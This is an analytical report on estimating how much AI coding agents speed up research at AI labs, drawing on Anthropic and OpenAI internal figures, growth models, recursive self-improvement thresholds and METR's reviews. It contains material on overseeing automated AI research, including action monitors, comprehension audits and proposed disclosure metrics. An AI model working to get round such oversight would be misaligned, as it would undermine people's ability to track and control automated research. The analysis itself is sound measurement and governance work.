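Anthropic runs a similar test on its models without a human partner. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the absolute numbers, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. They can't be converted into working hours either, because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

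Anthropic's project on supervising a strong model with a weak one allows a rougher but more direct comparison. The two researchers reached 23% in about a week, or 2.3 percentage points per person per working day. The agents reached 97% in 100 agent-workdays, or almost one point per agent-workday. By this measure, an agent did about 40% as much in a workday as a researcher, and the two researchers would have needed about four weeks at the same pace to match the agents.

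They probably couldn't have kept it up, since the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first. The 0.4 may therefore well be too low. The agents also look cheaper per point. If a researcher costs $1,000 a working day, the pair cost $10,000, or about $430 a point, while the agents used $18,000 of compute, or about $190 a point. The human figure would be higher still if it included the compute for the researchers' own experiments.

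Limits on transfer, however, lower the agents' value. The agents could try many variations to improve a score, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A method that works only in a small test is worth much less to a lab. If half of the agents' gain carried over and all of the researchers' did, an agent-workday would be worth 0.2 of a human one. The 800 hours also leave out people's work on the problem and the score, which a lab would have to repeat for every new problem.

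### Companies outside the AI labs

Other companies have given researchers the kind of data that AI labs keep private. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on tokens, which makes it more like an AI lab than most companies.

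He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of that rise could have happened without AI, so they compared each developer with their own earlier months and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate from this comparison is that AI increased pull requests by 46%. The increase was about 12% when developers first started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

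The spending figures are especially useful for judging internal use at the labs. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code tokens rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. At face value, each doubling of spending came with about 13% more pull requests, and each extra pull request cost about $45 in tokens. The low starting point exaggerates the growth in spending, because developers had only just begun using Claude Code in July 2025. Even so, treating growth in tokens as growth in help would have overstated it by a factor of more than ten.

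Reviewers' workload also grew, with each handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, but He and colleagues point out that this check would miss many defects. They also found a 44% gain in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Labs often rewrite much of their research code, so the larger figure may be more relevant to them.

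Studies of many companies find that AI coding tools increase the amount of code more than the amount of software that reaches users. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises work by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed 300 million work events from more than 700 companies. After a company introduced coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30% on average and its merge requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams closed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. Reviews took 49% longer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

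In AI research, too, engineers can merge far more code without improving their lab's models much faster if they are waiting for chips or for someone to decide which results to believe.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published some data on what its research organisation gets from its agents. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and researchers asked other teams for technical help less often. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

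He and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing people who started using AI at different times. OpenAI could compare researchers who had the same chip allocation in the same month but used agents to different degrees. Heavy users might still be better researchers, or have work that suits agents, so the comparison would be most convincing if it followed the same people over time.

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed. An automated classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded or failed. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the rates could be too high if agents fail more often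 on those tasks.

Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks, Anthropic's hardest category, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI's successes include tasks where people stepped in, so the two companies' rates aren't comparable.

The value of an agent hour depends heavily on how long people spend intervening. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and an agent that runs for three hours succeeds 60% of the time. If steering the agent takes the researcher one hour, and the researcher redoes the task by hand when the agent fails, the expected time is 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 hours. The agent saves 2.6 hours, so each agent hour is worth almost 0.9 human hours. If steering takes three hours, the saving falls to 0.6 hours, and each agent hour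 is worth 0.2 human hours. OpenAI reports whether people intervened but not for how long.

### What a pause can reveal

If a lab's staff lost their agents for a month but kept the same chips and colleagues, the drop in what they finished would in principle be a direct estimate of what the agents contribute. METR has suggested something similar for its surveys, taking away some respondents' AI access for a month. A short pause would hide the loss, because people could put off the jobs that suit agents and catch up later. In a long pause, the loss would shrink over time as people relearned how to work without agents.

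OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 interrupted its research. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

Those three numbers imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. The workloads were reinforcement learning, so the figures show which models OpenAI's researchers were training and experimenting on. They don't include the chips that ran the researchers' coding agents. Researchers could still use agents based on other models, and their agent use was much higher in mid-August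 than in early July.

The 59.2% fall was also measured from an unusual baseline. Reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply after OpenAI shut down its container service on 20 July, and most of the Astra-class compute between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI published how many chips the researchers used during these weeks but not whether they learned less, so even the effect of losing Astra for experiments is unknown.

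The episode does show how quickly researchers put spare chips to other uses, which would complicate a true test of the agents. If OpenAI switched off its staff's agents for a month, other researchers would probably use the freed chips for experiments within days. Any drop in output would then be the agents' contribution minus whatever the extra experiments produced.

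## Growth models: how leaving out internal use biases attribution

Surveys and experiments so far suggest that an agent-workday could be worth an eighth of a human workday or more than a whole one. Most studies of why AI is improving leave agents out, which amounts to assuming they are worth nothing. A simple growth model shows which other factors get credit for the agents' contribution and how large the resulting errors are.

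Analysts usually explain progress in two steps. They first compare models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. If a new model does better than its training compute would predict, they call the difference algorithmic progress, meaning that the lab has learned to get the same capability from less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likens this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra workers and capital don't explain. Analysts then explain the algorithmic progress by the people and computing power that labs put into research. Leaving out coding agents causes trouble in this second step because they do some of that research.

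### A model with agents in it

Suppose a lab has N researchers and an amount K of research compute, not counting the chips that run its agents. For every workday of its researchers, its agents run for a workdays, each worth q human workdays. The lab's effective research labour L and its pace of research progress Y are then

L = N × (1 + q × a)

Y = L^α × K^β

The term 1 + q × a is the average uplift that surveys are meant to measure. The exponents α and β are weights. If α is 0.5, doubling research labour makes progress 41% faster.

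Suppose that over some period the lab's staff grows 1.5-fold, its research compute triples, and a rises from about 0 to 3.1, with q at 0.3 and both weights at 0.5. The 3.1 is OpenAI's figure for mid-August 2026, and the other numbers are invented. Effective labour grows 1.5 × 1.93 = 2.9-fold, and progress becomes 2.95 times as fast.

On their own, the extra staff would have made progress 1.22 times as fast, the extra compute 1.73 times and the agents 1.39 times. These factors multiply to 2.95, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of the summed logarithms. Staff then account for 19% of the growth, compute 51% and agents 30%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

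| Worth of an agent-workday (q) | Pace of progress | People | Compute | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 human workdays | 2.43 times | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 2.95 times | 19% | 51% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.30 times | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A tenfold difference in q changes the agents' share only about threefold, so a rough estimate of q would already be useful.

The formula for Y assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. That assumption may be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues call the one attempt they cite to measure this inconclusive. If Y were instead the harmonic mean of L and K, which the scarcer input limits more tightly, progress would still be about 2.95 times as fast as at the start with agents, but only twice as fast without them. The agents would matter slightly more because staff had grown more slowly than compute and become the scarce input. But if compute stayed at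 three times its starting level, progress could never be more than six times as fast as at the start, however many agents were added.

### Agents that look like better ideas

An analyst who knows the right weights but has data only on staff and compute would expect progress to become 2.12 times as fast. It actually becomes 2.95 times as fast, which leaves a factor of 1.39 unexplained, or 30% of the growth measured in logarithms. The agents' work accounts for all of this residual, but the analyst would probably attribute it to better ideas. If q were 1, the residual would be nearly half of the growth.

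A lab keeps its ideas, but its agents can work only while it gives them chips. If the lab in the example used its agents' chips to serve customers instead, its research would slow by 28%. An analyst who had attributed the agents' contribution to growth to ideas would not predict this slowdown.

The residual can also be zero even when agents contribute a lot. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries including farming and semiconductors that steady progress takes ever more research. If finding ideas became 28% less productive over the period, this would cancel out the agents' contribution almost exactly, and staff and compute would seem to explain all the progress.

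### Agents that look like chips or people

Instead of choosing the weights, an analyst can estimate them from past data, by looking for the values that fit best. In logarithms the true relationship is

ln Y = α ln N + β ln K + α z, where z = ln(1 + q × a)

The analyst has no data on z. Let d_N be the amount by which z tends to rise when ln N rises by one and ln K stays the same, and let d_K be the same for compute. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias, and the estimated weights come out as

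weight on people = α + α × d_N

weight on compute = β + α × d_K

A growth model that omits the agents therefore attributes their contribution to whichever measured input grew alongside them. If the agents' contribution in the example rose in step with compute, the estimated weight on compute would be 0.80 instead of 0.5, and compute would seem to explain 81% of the growth. If it rose in step with staff, the weight on people would be 1.31, and people would seem to explain 49%. In both cases there would be no residual, and the analyst might conclude that the growth model was excellent.

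Forecasts would be less accurate, though. The analyst who estimated a weight of 0.80 would expect a lab that doubled its experiments to progress 74% faster, but the lab would progress only 41% faster if its number of agents stayed the same.

A growth model that leaves out agents is more likely to credit their contribution to chips than to people, because agents run on chips and a lab can add both faster than it can hire. A regression can't separate the effects of two things that always move together, so more data wouldn't help much unless it included periods when agent use and chips moved separately. OpenAI may have had such a period in 2026, when the median researcher's spending on agents levelled off in early summer and then roughly quadrupled within weeks. But nobody publishes a monthly measure of research progress, and the effects of heavy agent use in August might not be visible until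 months later.

### Counting the same chips twice

The model excludes the agents' chips from K, but outside estimates of a lab's compute usually include them, and labs appear to book them under research and development. Suppose experiments and training grew threefold, as before, and agents ended up with a fifth of all research compute, roughly the highest of the earlier estimates for Anthropic. Total research compute then grew 3.75-fold. An analyst who uses this total attributes 61% of the growth in progress to compute instead of 51%. Of the 30% that came from agents, 10 points are then attributed to compute and 20 to the residual.

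An analyst who adds agent hours to the model to fix this problem, but leaves the agents' chips in the compute total, counts those chips twice. People then account for 19% of growth, compute for 61% and agents for 30%, which adds up to 110%. The residual of minus 10% makes it look as though the lab's ideas got worse.

Agents also use chips that the lab could have used for experiments. If the lab's total research compute tripled and agents took a fifth of it, compute for experiments would have grown only 2.4-fold, and progress would be 2.64 times as fast instead of 2.95. Without agents, progress would have been only 2.12 times as fast, so their net effect is a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.39 if the compute they use is ignored. To calculate either factor, an analyst needs the agents' share of the lab's research compute, which is unpublished.

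### Why undercounting can exaggerate forecasts

Leaving agents out makes AI's part in past progress look too small, and it can make future progress look more explosive than it will be. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a METR researcher, asked when AI progress would start to feed on itself. Because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping a little with its own development to AI doing all of it, the economists use a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if outside inputs such as researchers and training compute stay fixed.

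Whether this happens depends on a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

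- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year around 2024, which makes this number about 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points.
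- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown.

Given the first two numbers, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. A year's threefold gain in efficiency would add seven points, which at that rate would roughly triple research effort. That would produce another threefold gain in efficiency, with no new staff or chips.

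Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had raised their output fourfold, which is a compound gain of 9% per point over 16 points. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's own output, which is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

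The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff later doubled to 12-fold within a few months. According to Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year. At that rate, research effort would have to double within about two months to grow by 15% per point. So even these very weak polls don't put Anthropic clearly over the threshold.

Uncounted agents enter growth models through the return to research. To measure the growth of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues take the growth rates of staff, experiments and agents' inference, and weight each by its share of research spending. Their table of evidence lists "No data available" for the inference share. They assumed that the share was still small, and they took the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, when the share certainly was small. The two numbers are consistent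 because both describe a time before agents mattered.

Someone who updated only the progress figure would get the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency now grows ninefold a year, twice as fast in logarithms as before. Suppose also that agents take 5% of research spending and their inference grows 100-fold every six months, while staff and experiments still triple every year. OpenAI said in a July 2026 statement, which the economists quote, that its internal coding inference grew at that 100-fold rate as a share of its research compute.

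| | Agents left out | Agents counted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort, per year | 3-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Return to research, if efficiency triples each year | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Gain per index point needed | 15% | 21% |
| Return to research, if efficiency grows ninefold each year | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| Gain per index point needed | 8% | 11% |

With ninefold growth, the estimate of 9% a point is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if the analyst leaves agents out and below it if the analyst counts them. An analyst who leaves them out would attribute the extra progress to a high return on the old effort, when the lab was in fact putting in more effort. A forecast based on that mistake would treat the extra progress as a source of further growth.

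An analyst who counts 2026's agents correctly will still underestimate returns to research if they measure progress too soon. Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research effort gives the right answer only when both have been steady for a while, and progress takes time to catch up after a sudden jump in effort. Cunningham and colleagues list this problem among their next steps.

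In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They describe several ways an acceleration could die out, such as shortages of data or compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Growth can also fizzle out because agents are good at improving some parts of model training and poor at others, and this case is particularly relevant to attribution. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and agents cut the cost of one by a factor of ten, the total cost falls only by a factor of 1.8, and further work on that process can reduce it very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. An analyst who measured AI's contribution during the spurt and projected it forward would be far too optimistic, even with perfect data on agents.

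### Weights based on spending

Cunningham and colleagues use spending shares as weights because of a standard result in economics. A company that wants the most output for its money spends until the last dollar on each input adds the same amount of output. Under that condition, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so an analyst can use the company's accounts to work out how much the input matters.

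The rule gives strangely small numbers when applied to agents. The economists show that the response of research effort to capability should equal the agents' share of research spending multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They use a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, from a 2023 study they consider out of date. If agents account for 5% of research spending, one extra index point should raise research effort by only 0.75% to 1.5%, compared with 9% in the staff survey. A lab would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on agents to reach the 15% threshold.

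The simple model has the same problem. If spending on agents is 5% of the total, the rule holds, and the ratio is OpenAI's 3.1, an agent-workday would be worth about 0.04 human workdays, less than a third of the lowest survey estimate.

The rule is a poor guide here because OpenAI's staff don't pay for agents and have no limit on them. A researcher will therefore start another agent whenever it seems worth typing the request, so the last agent hour is probably worth less than it costs. If so, the spending share overstates what one more hour would add. But the early hours may be worth many times their cost, and the spending share doesn't measure that. Attribution requires the total value of all the hours since the lab had no agents, which depends on the average value of an hour, not the value of the last one.

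Some evidence suggests that the two differ a lot. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run, so the point where they levelled off is uncertain. Still, q probably falls as a lab adds agents to the same problem. An analyst who measured q in 2025, when agents were few, would therefore overstate their contribution in 2026 if the models had stayed the same.

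Another difficulty is that the models themselves improved. A better model leads a lab's staff to use agents more and also raises the lab's benchmark scores, so use and progress would rise together even if agents had contributed nothing. Willison (2026) guesses that the late-July jump in OpenAI's spending came from staff gaining access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, the timing shows that Astra increased agent use, but not that agents helped to build Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to a usable state. To look for a contribution from agents, an analyst would have to compare agent use in one period with progress in a later one.

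Better models also make each agent hour worth more, which usage logs don't record. If q doubled from 0.15 to 0.3 while researchers kept running 3.1 agent-workdays per workday, the lab in the example would progress 15% faster. An analyst who had perfect logs but assumed a fixed q would put that 15% in the residual.

### Did agents cause the acceleration of 2024?

These errors are only as large as the agents' contribution, which was close to zero until recently. The clearest speed-up in AI progress came before then. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete accelerated by 40% starting in October 2024.

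The first widely used coding agents came out in 2025, with Claude Code in February and Codex in April. Agents in their current form therefore can't have caused an acceleration that began in April 2024. Researchers had chatbots and autocomplete, but these are unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of the whole field. In the model, a 1.9-fold speed-up with q at 0.3 would require 8.7 agent-workdays per human workday, almost three times OpenAI's ratio in August 2026.

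Epoch AI attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the reinforcement learning that labs use to train them. It puts growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. It also tested several shapes of curve on four measures of capability and reports strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of them. A pair of separate straight lines predicted new data best. This pattern fits one change of method better than a feedback loop, which would make the line bend upwards continuously.

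OpenAI reports that its median researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Extending the summer's growth in agent hours backwards gives about 0.1 agent-workdays per human workday in January. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to coding inference suggests a lower ratio, perhaps 0.02. The next table uses the 0.1 ratio and a weight of 0.5 on labour to show how much faster agents would have made research at each date.

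| Date | Agent-workdays per human workday | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| January 2026 | about 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Start of June 2026 | at most 1 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | 1.14 | 1.39 | 2.02 |

Leaving out agents changes a study's results by a few percent at most if its data end in 2025. If the data include the summer of 2026, the error could be anywhere from 14% to a factor of two. The effect on public benchmarks probably comes even later, because research takes time to reach a released model. OpenAI may not be typical, and the bias would start earlier for a lab that adopted agents earlier.

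Sceptics point to the lack of acceleration in public data. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked in an essay title where the "intelligence explosion" was, and he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If that is right, it counts against the idea that each agent was becoming much more useful for research. But agents' total contribution could still have grown despite flat results on a fixed set of tasks, because a lab can run many more agents. Capability could also have followed a steady trend while that contribution grew, if ideas were getting harder to find.

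### Has research at Anthropic doubled in speed?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

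METR's November estimate of a doubling uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Globaia reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates extends well above and below two, so the data can't show whether the rate has doubled.

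The estimate also depends on which models an analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about METR's report, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos came out and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model, to about 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. According to Globaia, METR says the 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up, or may be too low if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

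Anthropic's statement and METR's can be reconciled because they concern different quantities. METR's twofold figure covers every cause of faster progress, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI, which is a factor of 1.74. AI could therefore have sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of less than two while its models improved twice as fast.

That 80% is the kind of attribution the growth model describes, and METR had much better data for it than any outsider. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But K in the growth model is mostly compute for experiments, and a lab could run far more experiments without training its final models on more chips. Readers can't check how METR separated the agents' contribution from that of extra experiments because of Anthropic's redactions.

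In the model, a factor of 1.74 from AI means that effective research labour roughly tripled. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, each agent-workday would have to be worth about 0.65 human workdays. If Anthropic has 3,000 researchers and engineers, its ratio would be 30, and each agent-workday would have to be worth about 0.07 human workdays. Both values are possible, and Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing its ratio.

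Agents don't perfectly explain the timing either. The break in METR's trend is in October 2025, but Anthropic's internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, so it must have been tiny the autumn before. According to Globaia, Claude was leading 1% of the company's research work in March 2026, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and finally 26% in August. When Anthropic's staff rated the same tasks, they chose the same level as Claude had 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time.

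If agents were the main cause, progress should have sped up slightly in late 2025 and much more by the summer. METR thinks that AI's contribution grew over time and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. For the doubling to be steady, those other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that progress kept speeding up and that a single straight line fitted to a year of scores shows only the average rate.

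Globaia also summarises an analysis by three writers at the publication Scheme, who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They suggest that one larger training run could explain much of the change, leaving a real speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explanation, although it concerns the trend in compute and not any single run.

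Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI's speed-up of research was a one-time jump or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's estimate into its own model of AI development, with AI alone making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even its most bullish forecaster had given a pace that fast less than a 4% chance. If the speed-up was a one-time jump and today's pace holds, 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If it is a loop, the group's model gives four to five years.

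## Proposed measurements and who could check them

To tell a one-time jump in research speed from a feedback loop, an analyst would need to know how much work a lab's agents did each month and how much an hour of that work was worth. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold most of the raw data. They have published parts of it, but in different units and for different groups of staff, so outsiders can't combine them.

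### What a lab would record

A usable series would have five parts, with definitions that stay the same from month to month.

| Monthly record | Error in attribution it would remove |
|---|---|
| Tokens, split into new input, cached input and output, for each model | Mistaking a higher price or a longer history for more work, or a better model for better ideas |
| Internal inference in chip hours | Counting the agents' chips twice, once as experiments and once as help |
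| Agent hours, with idle time removed | Crediting agents' work to chips, staff or ideas, or counting waiting as work |
| Research phase that the agents served | Assuming that an agent hour is worth the same in every kind of work |
| Human time spent on the same work | Guessing how much human work an agent hour replaces |

Idle time needs a careful definition. Suppose an agent is open for eight hours. It reads and writes for two, waits for tests for three and waits for a person for three. If it saved a researcher one hour, it saved 0.125 human hours per agent hour when the lab counts all eight hours, 0.2 when it leaves out the wait for a person, and 0.5 when it counts only reading and writing. A lab could publish all three components and let readers choose which to count. Anthropic can probably calculate them already, since its monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect.

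The breakdown by phase is most useful if the lab also records human time by the same phases. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. For example, a team might spend 70 hours building and running experiments and 30 hours choosing and interpreting them. If agents cut the 70 hours to 7, the same work takes 37 hours, and people spend 81% of that on choosing and interpreting. Token counts would show heavy use of agents for coding, but the lab would need the time records to see that more coding agents would now add little.

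### What researchers and labs have proposed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. Most of the group worked at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. None of the measures counts tokens or agent hours, but several would fill other rows of the table.

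The closest proposal is to break down a lab's compute into stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. One classifier would tag each job on the computing cluster, and another would tag the agents' logs. Chan and colleagues think this is fairly feasible because labs probably track their compute closely already. They also suggest comparing internal inference with inference for customers, since growth in both may only mean that the company is growing. They would count compute in calculations rather than chip hours. Counting calculations could understate internal use because agents spend so much of their time rereading stored text.

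Another measure, the capital share, is compute's share of all research spending:

capital share = 100 × research compute costs / total research spending

According to Anthropic's accounts, compute made up about 61% of its combined spending on compute and staff in the first half of 2026. But this share doesn't show how the compute was used. If a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, another $10 million of compute raises the share from 60% to 64%, whether the money goes to agents or to a training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the share alongside a breakdown of compute by use.

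To measure human time, they suggest software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, directing an agent and reviewing its output. It would miss time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and employees may not want it on their computers.

Chan and colleagues describe headcount, the compute breakdown and the capital share as relatively straightforward ways for companies to track how far automation has gone. Governments could collect the compute and capital figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. They warn that most of the fourteen measures show automation only after it has happened. A lab could also automate nearly everything without speeding up much, until it removes one last bottleneck.

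*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its metrics would make it slow down. It proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. Work on a piece would stop if nobody understood it well enough.

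Anthropic plans to publish its own metrics regularly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes three, covering the work Claude leads, the oversight of agents and the use of compute. According to Business Today, Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable figures. Anthropic must have known the total compute for "AI-driven AI R&D" to calculate safety's share of it, and that total is close to what an analyst of internal use needs. Anthropic could presumably publish the total as a share of research compute without measuring anything new.

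OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It promised to keep publishing even without such a law. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make labs publish their progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

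OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, gives more detail. Labs would publish reports on how they track this progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's body for evaluating advanced AI, and certified outside assessors would check them. The proposal leaves CAISI to develop the measurements, so a lab could support all of it without committing to publish any figure on internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticises the proposal for presenting its obligations as a list when they have to happen in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. That seems right for measurement, because assessors can't check a figure until CAISI has a method and has certified people to apply it.

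Existing laws require less. Chan and colleagues cite a California law that requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. As Chan and colleagues describe them, neither requirement would produce a count of agent use.

### METR's review of a staff survey

Surveys are the simplest of these measurements to run, but a review by METR shows how easily they go wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

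METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely" (below 50%), so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and a heading referred to abilities that the company didn't expect to see.

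Five people gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the unanimous result would be compatible with up to about 18% of staff disagreeing, at 95% confidence.

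METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field. It also objected to the question itself, because agents that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could speed up research enormously without replacing a researcher.

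METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to research. If Anthropic counted internal inference as a separate input, the tracking would produce part of the missing series.

### Designs that measure value

A lab can also test what its agents add by experiment whenever it gives its staff a new model. Suppose it has 40 research teams and gives the model to ten more of them every four weeks, in random order. In the first four weeks, the ten teams with the model go from 20 finished experiments a week to 26, while the others go from 20 to 22. New chips or a deadline would affect both groups, so the model's effect is the difference between 26 and 22, or 18%.

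Random order also removes a weakness of studies like the one by He and colleagues, in which the developers who started using AI early may have differed from the rest. But teams share code, so those still waiting would benefit from what the others built, and the comparison would understate the gain. Some teams might also save up work for the new model. The last ten teams would wait twelve weeks, by which time the lab may have a newer model. As in METR's pilot, the result would measure only the gain over the previous model.

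To measure what agents add in total, the lab would have to withhold them from a random selection of people or tasks. This needn't cost much. If agents double people's output, withholding them from 2% of staff costs the lab about 1% of its output. The number of tasks the lab needs in each group is roughly

n = 16 × s² / d²

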